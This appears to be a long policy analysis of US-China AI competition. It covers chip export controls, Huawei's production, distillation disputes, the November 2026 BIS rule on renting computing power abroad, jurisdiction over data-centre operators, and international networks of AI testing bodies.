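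Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much power it could support, and used Huawei's sales to estimate the number of chips. It checked the result against the site's electrical substation and backup generators. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the site holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. It also cites an estimate that Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing for the same electricity, so a Chinese site would have about 40 percent of the computing capacity of a site with equal power that used those chips.

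The gap in chip production is even wider than the gap between the two buildings, which may not be representative. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. Half of its chips this year use a slower substitute. Of the 750,000 that use high-bandwidth memory, about 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. In Epoch AI's model, the stockpile runs out this year.

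The United States received between 60 and 63 percent of new AI computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*. China received 18 percent of the chips over the whole period, nearly twice its share of the computing power.

Chinese developers can use more chips than Chinese factories make. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts China's access at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026, including domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. It expects 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 percent of the capacity on American-designed chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated only 2.8 million. It warned that such figures are very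 uncertain and called for Washington to require suppliers to identify their customers.

DeepSeek has had more trouble replacing Nvidia's chips in training than in serving users. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek was still answering most requests on Western hardware at the time. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, which covers a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, puts the company's allocation at about 16,000 Huawei accelerators and reports that Ascend chips did part of the training for its V4 model. TechNode reported that by December 2026 DeepSeek was using Huawei's newer chips for a substantial part of V4.1 Flash's live traffic.

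The same analysis examines a claim by another Chinese company, Meituan, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware can train large models, and the controls have made training them slower and more expensive but haven't prevented it.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

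Stanford University's AI Index drew a more dramatic conclusion, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. It said the gap had "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. That percentage means little because it compares ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 on a scale with an arbitrary zero point. The ratings come from Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. If they work like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means that people preferred the American model about 56 percent of the time. Arena also tests what people like in an answer, which is only part of what a model can do.

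A six-month gap looks surprisingly small when the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power. Part of the reason is that each improvement takes several times as much computing as the last. If the effective computing power behind leading models multiplies by *g* each year, counting better methods as well as more chips, an advantage of *x* times is worth about

12 × ln(*x*) / ln(*g*) months

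*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that a 16-fold advantage would by itself give a lead of about 13 months, which implies a *g* of about 13 in this formula. Doubling the American advantage to 32-fold would then add only a little over three months.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the effect of selling more chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million H200s would exceed what China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the sale would raise Chinese access from 4.6 million to 7.6 million H100-equivalents. This would shorten the lead by a little more than two months, not counting any effect on the American side. The sale could still greatly increase the number of users Chinese companies could serve.

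Export controls explain only part of the 16-fold difference. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the biggest American cloud companies would invest $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts $102 billion, a ratio of about 7.5. If Chinese companies could buy the same chips at the same prices, and both sides spent similar shares on AI, the computing gap would be nearer 7.5 than 16. The remaining factor of about two corresponds to three or four months. This probably underestimates the controls' effect, because companies that can't buy the chips they want have less reason to build data centres.

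### Denying capability and changing conduct

Almost none of these controls have required a Chinese developer to do anything. Moonshot could adopt every safety test that American officials recommend and still have no right to buy a B300, so they give it no incentive to change.

American officials have not set an end point for the restrictions, either. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian inferred from the range of policies that the goal was the largest lead possible. That is a coherent policy for weakening a rival, but it gives the rival's companies nothing to bargain over.

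The January 2026 policy came closer to leverage because it offered chips on conditions. A Chinese buyer that wants H200s has to screen its customers and prevent military users from accessing the chips, and the applicant has to list remote users headquartered in China and several other countries. These requirements also give chip suppliers some of the information they otherwise lack.

If the buyer is a cloud company, one licence condition requires the applicant to verify that nobody will pass on weights trained on the chips to users whom the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a developer that rented the chips from publishing its model for anyone to download. *C* is therefore large for a company whose business depends on open weights, and the company may prefer slower chips without the condition.

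The controls may also have changed Chinese developers' conduct in ways Washington did not request. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China has concentrated on spreading cheap, near-frontier open-weight models, in large part because of American export controls. Chinese developers also had commercial reasons to do this, since free models win users abroad. If the controls did contribute, they helped spread the kind of model that governments find hardest to withdraw.

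### Smuggling, efficiency and distillation

Smuggling reduces the loss from a chip ban without requiring technical progress. Smugglers bring in finished chips, as well as memory for the chips Huawei makes itself. But memory alone would not make Huawei competitive. Epoch AI calculates that even if the company smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

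Chinese developers have also learned to get more work out of the chips they have. SemiAnalysis describes how they process many users' requests together and use separate machines for reading a prompt and writing an answer. Huawei designed its 950PR, which has the slower memory, for reading prompts, where memory speed matters less. American developers can copy such methods, so they narrow the gap only while they stay secret or suit Chinese hardware better.

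Distillation uses computing power that American companies have already paid for. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In one study, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Matching a frontier model takes far more data than this.

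Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The Next Web reported that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

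China rejected American accusations that its developers distil aggressively and maliciously. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. That defence has some merit, since companies everywhere distil their own large models into smaller ones and no law forbids distillation itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict distilling their models to build a competitor. The Chinese embassy also rejected accusations that Moonshot had distilled American models and trained on restricted chips in third countries such as Thailand, calling them entirely unfounded.

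It is hard to tell how much distillation matters. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without it. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the term "drafting" for the ways Chinese developers benefit from following American ones, as a cyclist does when riding in a leader's slipstream. Drafting includes distillation, adopting methods that American developers have already proved, buying the same training data later at a lower price, and espionage. The article estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

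These estimates probably exaggerate the effect of copying. The lead is six or seven months shorter than computing power alone would predict, and the estimates attribute that whole difference to help from America. Part of it could instead reflect good engineering by Chinese developers, who employ many of the world's best researchers.

American developers' efforts to block distillation are a rough test of how much it helps Chinese models. Anthropic has improved its detection of distillation and charges for suspicious requests even when its model refuses to answer. It says these measures have so far cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent and may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, but it is not sure they will keep working. If they do, and distillation is as important as Khan thinks, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027.

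In Farrell and Newman's terms, Anthropic itself has both kinds of power over distillers, because it can see their questions and close their accounts. The US government has jurisdiction over Anthropic but relied mainly on a public warning in September, so the second requirement, institutions able to use the hub, was only partly met.

### China's counter-controls

China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that go into the magnets in electric motors, missiles and many other products. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring export licences for several of them. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said in June that China had "cornered the market" and put the world in a "crunch". The US and China announced a framework deal that month.

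Soon afterwards, in July, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, after blocking them in April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, tied the decision to China resuming shipments of these materials, according to SemiAnalysis. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the sales, but Lutnick's explanation is unusually direct evidence that a counter-threat worked.

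In October 2025 Beijing went further and announced that some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, or made with Chinese rare-earth technology, would need licences, a rule closely resembling the American foreign direct product rule. The United States had just extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. After the two presidents met, each government suspended its new rule for a year. By the test set out earlier, China's threat worked because American manufacturers had few quick substitutes (a high *L*) and Washington gave up little by suspending a new rule (a low *C*).

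Beijing has also limited purchases of American chips. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report that regulators told new data-centre projects that had received state money to use only domestic AI chips. In May 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had largely conceded the Chinese market.

China can benefit from limiting purchases of American chips even though it is short of them. Each H200 that a Chinese company installs might later need an American replacement, and a guaranteed market gives Huawei money and experience. The limit leaves Chinese developers with less computing power now but less exposure to American pressure later. It also removes the leverage that the January policy might have given Washington, which can't demand conditions in return for chips that Beijing won't let its companies buy.

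Farrell and Newman revised their argument in light of these events in *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs article. They wrote that the United States was learning what it is like to be a target, and now had to defend itself in a world where other powers had chokepoints of their own. The original paper had already named the EU and, increasingly, China as states that could use hubs, so this is more a change of emphasis than a new theory. But it changes the advice that follows, because a state that expects retaliation should include the other side's likely response in *K*, the cost of carrying out its own threat.

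They also argued that the Trump administration was destroying the institutions it needed to use American hubs well, by cutting the staff who analyse information and coordinate policy. BIS took a year to confirm that its headquarters rule was still in force, which fits this complaint. In November 2026, however, BIS issued a much more ambitious rule on who may rent the chips.

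## Making data-centre operators check who rents computing power

Chinese developers that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them from data centres in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, called this kind of access "a path of least resistance" around export controls.

By November 2026, about a fifth of China's computing power was rented, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Among clusters large enough to train leading models, the rented share was about a third, equivalent to some 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk calls these figures illustrative, and its April estimate of the overall rented share was more than a third. Epoch AI tracked overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants, and three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, held about 94 percent of the capacity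 it tracked.

Renting also gives governments an opportunity that chip sales don't. A supplier loses track of a chip after selling it, but a data-centre operator serves its customers every day, bills them and can cut off their access. Operators can therefore be useful intermediaries if a government can make them ask who their customers are.

### What the November rule requires

BIS set out to require these checks in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule binds companies while BIS collects comments and decides whether to revise it. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

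The main provision is a worldwide end-use control, which depends on what a buyer will do with the chips rather than where the buyer is. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to any foreign data centre that it knows provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate total processing performance" to restricted companies. This measure is the sum of the processing scores of the chips those companies can use. A supplier also counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that the centre meets this condition.

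Restricted companies are the same ones that the headquarters test for chip sales covers, from China, Macau and 21 other places. Suppliers must also consider indirect ownership and control, because BIS expects some Chinese groups to spin off companies to avoid the rule.

An operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work between linked sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "linked data centres" count as one if they share resources and balance workloads as a unit, even if their only connection is digital.

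The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre bought them for European customers and later wants to rent more than the threshold to Chinese ones, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. Operators that were already providing such services before the rule have 90 days to get a licence. In guidance on 1 December, BIS gave the deadline as 17 February 2027, as VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is now the US government's term for AI.)

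An existing operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". That should worry a company that plans to expand, but it is a weaker threat to one that already has all the chips it wants. WilmerHale also points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence for an existing service would lift.

A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will reach restricted users. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved companies.

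The end-use control has two large gaps. It does not apply to computing used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks the next video on a social network, provided the supplier reports the arrangement. It also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. Under the current wording, a Chinese developer that loses its servers in Johor could rent some in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

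### How the threshold compares with a frontier cluster

BIS did not convert the threshold into numbers of chips, but a National Law Review (2026) article did. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a processing score of 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

These chips would fill 95 standard servers. Only 223 of the newer B300 chips, which score 54,000 each, are needed to exceed the threshold. The Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive more than twice as much computing power a year without a licence.

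Frontier developers use much larger clusters. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply that SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, roughly 1,500 times the threshold. The American company Oracle had planned to lease 100,000 chips to China's Tencent, about 130 times the threshold even if they were only H100s.

If 758 H100s ran at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, a common rate in large training runs, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. They would need almost 13 months to reach 10^25 operations, the point at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

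The threshold is low enough to cover running models for users as well as training them. The same 758 chips could hold at most about 40 copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3, with little memory left to run them. A Chinese company serving millions of people abroad from one linked network could easily need more chips than that.

### From the chip seller to the developer

The figures in this example are invented. A Taiwanese server maker sells 500 B300s to a data centre in Spain, which rents 300 of them to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller then rents them to a developer in Beijing. The 300 chips have a combined score of 16.2 million, so the arrangement is above the threshold.

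The server maker has to ask the Spanish company for the results of its customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. It should keep the answers and be ready to give them to BIS. If the Spanish company refuses or can't provide enough information, that is a red flag. Unless the server maker resolves the doubt before shipping, BIS will presume that the server maker knew of a prohibited use.

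Even if the answers reveal no problem and the sale needs no licence, the seller must warn the buyer that any later change to a restricted use requires BIS's permission. The seller must also tell the buyer to follow BIS's guidance on customer checks, according to another National Law Review (2026) article.

The Spanish company has the harder job. Its customer is a Singaporean reseller with no Chinese parent, but the rule covers indirect access, so the company needs to know whom the reseller serves. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to that information.

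The rule can apply even if no Chinese company uses the computing power directly. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that the rule covers giving access to a customer that trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. Read literally, this could cover a Spanish developer that rents the chips and sells its chatbot to a business in Shanghai. A data-centre operator has no obvious way of knowing who buys its customers' products.

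| Party | What it must find out | Records and notices | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker | Who uses the data centre and who owns them | Keeps the centre's customer checks and warns the buyer about later uses | For shipping without a required licence |
| Data centre | Who its customers are, who owns them and whom they serve | Keeps its checks and shows them to the seller | For an unlicensed change of use, even if it imported nothing |
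| Reseller | Who its own customers are, if the centre asks | Gives its answers to the centre | Unclear if it neither holds nor controls the hardware |
| Developer in Beijing | Nothing | None | No licensing duty, but it can lose the service |

If the data centre were in Johor instead of Spain, the server maker would need a licence for all 500 chips, whoever the final user was, unless the buyer had an American parent company.

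### Reliance on private firms and host governments

BIS expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year, according to ChinaTalk, so companies will do most of the checking themselves, and some have financial reasons to be lenient. DayOne runs the two largest Johor sites and gets 69 percent of its revenue from one technology company that has a short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this customer is probably ByteDance. Such an operator could lose most of its business by turning away a single tenant. It would also benefit from a broad reading of the exception for recommender systems, and BIS may struggle to verify from Washington that a cluster never trains a chatbot.

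Smugglers have an even simpler motive, which is profit. A rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 internationally fetched about $2.8 million in China in October, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*.

Nvidia can put more pressure on an operator than most governments can, because it decides who gets its chips. TechRadar, citing the Financial Times, reports that in the summer Nvidia began telling foreign cloud companies that they must earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. It gave this instruction only verbally and applied it to future deals. It has also cut the number of approved Asian buyers by more than half this year.

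But the 51 percent condition is not a good substitute for the rule. A cloud company with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese developers and still meet Nvidia's condition, while exceeding BIS's threshold more than six times over.

Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks have also started asking clients to identify who uses their chips and prove that they follow the American rules, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Insider. Lenders have frozen work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance. Banks can refuse to lend without being certain that a deal is illegal, so they may stop some rentals that BIS would have licensed.

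American officials also need help from host governments, since they can't enter a data centre in Johor without Malaysia's consent. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not police American export controls but does not want companies to use Singapore to evade them. He promised tough measures against firms that break Singapore's laws, which leaves open what happens to a firm that breaks only American laws.

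The rule is meant to change host governments' incentives. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, more licence requirements or a lower status in its control system. When it reviews applications for the five named countries, it will also consider how well each one runs its own export controls and works with BIS. The United States is thus using its position as a supplier state to get Malaysia to press companies in Johor to turn away developers in Beijing.

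### Were the rentals already unlawful?

BIS claims that some of these rentals were illegal long before November. Its 2023 rule required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to the new rule's preamble, those words always covered a Chinese company that was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning that the company used more than half of the centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

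BIS's position has some textual support, because "for" is broader than "to". A supplier that builds a data centre around one Chinese tenant is, in an ordinary sense, supplying chips for that tenant.

But BIS had told companies that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The view that such services are not exports is nearly twenty years old, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, partly because many people saw a gap in BIS's powers, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill has not become law.

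Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past rentals "significant but contestable", which seems fair but slightly too mild. It is hard to see why BIS would have wanted a new statute if its 2023 rule already covered the most important cases. Its May 2026 guidance, which let data centres keep using installed chips, also weakened BIS's case.

The two controls also cover different cases. If a data centre rents 3,000 of its 10,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, the older control would not apply even on BIS's reading, because that is only 30 percent of the centre's capacity. But 3,000 chips are far above the new threshold. If a small centre rents 400 of its 600 H100s to the same developer, it is below the new threshold, but the older control would apply on BIS's reading.

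The new rule is easier to defend in court where it requires a seller to get a licence before shipping a chip, because BIS's role is to regulate exports. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the authority to require a licence for providing computing power alone. A foreign operator that changed customers without moving any hardware would therefore have the best case for challenging the rule. It might still choose not to sue, because BIS controls its supply of chips.

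### Early effects on Chinese developers

Some companies acted before the rule existed. Oracle cancelled its lease to Tencent in early November after American officials expressed concern. Since the rule took effect, Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, the Financial Times reported. Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information.

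Moonshot is unusually exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company usually puts out a major release about every six months (carried in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Moonshot expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until around the middle of 2027.

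This account of the worst case comes from one anonymous source. BIS will review licence applications one by one. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, where the rule's threshold still applies but chip shipments don't automatically need a licence. It also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, although the source said the computing power available in China could not make up the shortfall.

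Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, provides weaker evidence of the new restrictions' effect, because its GLM-5.5 model was already behind schedule, partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation. The company had planned to release the model in November, and a source said the restrictions could push the launch into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that anti-distillation measures affect intermediate releases sooner, while limits on remote computing mainly affect the large training runs behind flagship models.

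ChinaTalk modelled the wider effect and expects China's supply of frontier computing to fall a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028 for every 10 percentage points of its rented computing that the rule stops. The largest uncertainty is how much the rule will stop, which depends on licences, the recommender exception and leaks through intermediaries. American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation into one such intermediary, Singapore's Megaspeed, which reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

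If Chinese developers lost the third of their frontier computing power that they rent, the American advantage in computing power would grow by half. On the formula used earlier for converting computing power into time, that would add only about two months to the American lead in what models can do. These figures are averages, and companies differ widely. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other developers do. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on replacements.

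Like the chip controls, the rule has so far mainly denied computing power, and BIS has not said what would persuade it to grant a licence. But a rental licence would be a better bargaining tool than one for a chip sale, because BIS could make it temporary and renew it only if the developer kept its promises.

### Which governments have authority over the operators

The November rule applies to American chips in foreign data centres. A government could also use its authority over the company that runs a data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States to estimate how often this would be possible.

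International law lets a state claim jurisdiction on several grounds. The territorial principle covers what happens within its borders, and the nationality principle covers its citizens and companies abroad. Both can apply to the same data centre.

The researchers used an AI search tool, news reports, government announcements and industry databases to search for projects in 193 countries, and found them in 123. They reviewed every entry by hand and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied hardware or money. Since information about chips was public for few projects, they used investment as a proxy for computing power. Investment totalled $360 billion, including projects not yet built.

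| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18 percent | 48 percent | 56 percent |
| Chinese | 8 percent | 5 percent | 0 percent |
| Domestic (not American or Chinese) | 10 percent | 11 percent | 19 percent |
| Other foreign | 12 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Not identified | 53 percent | 36 percent | 25 percent |

To estimate the worldwide reach of the United States, Richardson and colleagues started with an outside estimate that 54 percent of computing capacity is on American soil, then added the American-run share of the rest:

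0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

One analysis estimates that about 76 percent of the world's computing capacity, and up to 80 percent of AI data-centre capacity, is within reach of American jurisdiction. It argues that authority over operators may be the second most far-reaching American means of influencing AI development abroad, after chip export controls. This authority can apply to chips already installed, and it would remain if foreign companies stopped buying American chips but kept American operators.

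The 76 percent figure is a rough estimate. It counts every project with no identified operator as non-American. Where the operator is known, projects run by American companies made up about three-quarters of the investment, and if the same share held for the rest, the total would be about 89 percent. But the sample undercounts China. If China has 10 percent of the world's capacity and American companies run half of what remains outside the United States, the total falls to 72 percent. Either way, most of the world's capacity seems to be within reach of American law.

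That is weak evidence about the capacity Chinese developers were renting. DayOne and Bridge Data Centres, the companies behind the three Johor sites, are both headquartered in Singapore, though the American investor Bain Capital backs Bridge. An order to American operators would have covered Oracle's site in Indonesia but almost none of the other overseas capacity that ChinaTalk discusses. To regulate the Johor sites, Washington needed its authority over the chips. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed processors in every AI project that disclosed its hardware, so this authority extends to many sites with local operators, including some of the large projects they found in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa.

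The US government has more leverage over an American operator when the operator is a large company with a lot of business at home. Oracle, for example, gave up a lease of 100,000 chips before BIS had published a rule. For this leverage to work, the operator also has to know what its customers are doing, and the study's broad definition makes it hard to judge whether it does. A company that provides only the building, power and cooling may have little idea who is using the servers.

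The law of the country where a data centre is located can limit what the operator's home government can make it do. If the US government ordered Microsoft to stop serving a French developer from a data centre near Paris, the developer could sue in France, and a court might order Microsoft to keep the service running. France could protect the building, but it could not easily run Microsoft's cloud without the company's software and engineers. The US government would therefore have a good chance of stopping the service, but doing so would give every European customer a reason to look for another provider.

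Orders for customer records could conflict with European data-protection law, which restricts handing personal data to foreign authorities. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States will have to negotiate such claims with host countries, as it has done under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad.

China has similar authority over its own operators, but far fewer of them operate abroad. Of the investment in the study that had an American or Chinese operator, Chinese companies accounted for all of it in eight countries and American companies for all of it in 26. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that President Trump has recently talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad. Such restrictions would reduce Washington's advantage by leaving more of the market to operators that the United States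 can't command.

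## Alliances between regulators and testing bodies in different countries

British government testers have examined several Anthropic and OpenAI models before release because the companies agreed to let them, even though Britain has no control over the chips the companies use and few laws that apply to their models. A government can sometimes get such cooperation through people in the other country who have similar goals and more influence there than foreigners do.

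### Officials who deal directly with each other

In the 1974 article that criticised Huntington, Keohane and Nye called such dealings between officials "transgovernmental relations". They meant direct contacts between parts of different governments that cabinets and chief executives do not control or closely guide. The term would apply if a British testing team and an American one decided between themselves to run the same test on a Chinese model, but not to a treaty that two foreign ministers sign on instructions, which is ordinary diplomacy.

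Contacts between regulators and testing bodies in different countries are common where officials know one another personally and where departments of the same government disagree. A department that is losing an argument at home can look abroad for a counterpart that shares its view, and each can then tell its own government that the other country is ready to act. International organisations help by bringing these officials together and influencing how they define the problem.

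Keohane and Nye give two examples of a smaller but more united country taking advantage of divisions in the American government: a dispute with Canada involving the weather bureau and another with Spain over military bases.

The international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter argued in *A New World Order* (2004) that networks of regulators, judges and legislators had become a main way of governing across borders. Some networks exchange information, some help members enforce their own laws, and others bring national rules closer together. AI testing bodies mostly exchange information, though they also bring national rules a little closer when they agree on common methods. They can't do much to help each other with enforcement because most of them have no law to enforce.

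Critics of these networks worry that parliaments can't supervise officials who settle matters among themselves. *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), a letter from the chair of a House of Commons committee to the UK AI Security Institute, gives a small example. The committee had asked to meet the institute in July, waited almost two months for a reply, and was then offered a date when its members were away.

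### Rule overlap, openings and unequal access

In *Domestic Institutions beyond the Nation-State*, Farrell and Newman (2014) asked how ties across borders change the rules inside each country. Their new interdependence approach starts from rule overlap, where two jurisdictions' rules cover the same conduct, usually because a company operates in both. Officials then disagree over whose rules apply and when.

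The disagreement creates what Farrell and Newman call opportunity structures, which are openings such as negotiations, joint committees or court cases where people who were losing at home can find allies abroad. Access is unequal. A regulator with a seat on a joint committee can use it to find allies, while a campaign group without a seat may only hear about the result.

An alliance that can't repeal existing rules may still be able to add new ones on top of them. Farrell and Newman (2015) call this cross-national layering in *The New Politics of Interdependence*. Over time, the added layer can transform the existing institutions. Most earlier accounts, including Drezner's, treated disputes over rules as contests between whole national systems, in which one side sets the standard and the other adjusts or loses influence.

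Farrell and Newman developed the idea from disputes over accounting standards and surveillance data. The long dispute over airline passenger records illustrates it. In November 2001 the United States required airlines flying there to give its customs service access to passengers' booking records. But EU law barred companies from sending personal data to countries that did not protect it adequately, so airlines risked American penalties if they withheld the records and European ones if they handed them over.

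European data-protection authorities objected to the transfers. Many interior ministries were more sympathetic, because they wanted to use such records themselves. The European Commission reached an agreement with Washington in 2004, and the European Parliament challenged it in court. The Parliament won in 2006, but only because the EU had used the wrong legal basis. Its victory moved the issue into a part of EU law where interior and justice ministers made the decisions and the Parliament had little say.

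The ministers made new agreements with the United States that allowed the transfer of passenger records to continue. On 27 April 2016 the EU adopted both the GDPR and its own system for collecting passenger records. Europe now had stricter privacy rules, but it also had a security programme that European officials might have struggled to get without the American demand.

Under weaponized interdependence, a state gets its way by watching a foreign target or cutting it off. Under the new interdependence approach, it succeeds because people inside the other jurisdiction want the same change and can use the foreign demand to win it. The passenger-data case has elements of both. Airlines that refused to share data could have lost their landing rights in the United States, which explains why the sharing began but not why Europe built a similar system of its own.

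### The international network of testing bodies

Many AI rules overlap, and since 2024 the bodies that test AI have had a shared forum, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission statement* (2024) lists the founders as government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus the European Commission, and describes them as technical organisations.

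In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). The new name left out "safety", which the Trump administration had already removed from the American member's name.

The network's members mainly share testing methods. They met in Seoul to continue work on international best practice, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* links to the document they produced. Shared methods would make it easier for one country to rely on another's tests, which was also the aim of Christoph's standard summary.

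Most evaluation bodies can't act on a bad result, but the European Commission can. If its AI Office used the network's methods to evaluate a model under the AI Act, a technique that British and Japanese scientists helped design could lead to a binding order against an American company. The Commission is not yet known to have evaluated a model this way.

China has a similar institute but is not a member of the network, so members have no regular contact through it with Chinese officials who might share their concerns about Chinese models.

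### British tests of American models

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has roughly 100 staff and £360 million of government backing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), will receive about $10 million this year. When Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to it for safety testing, and it published findings within six days.

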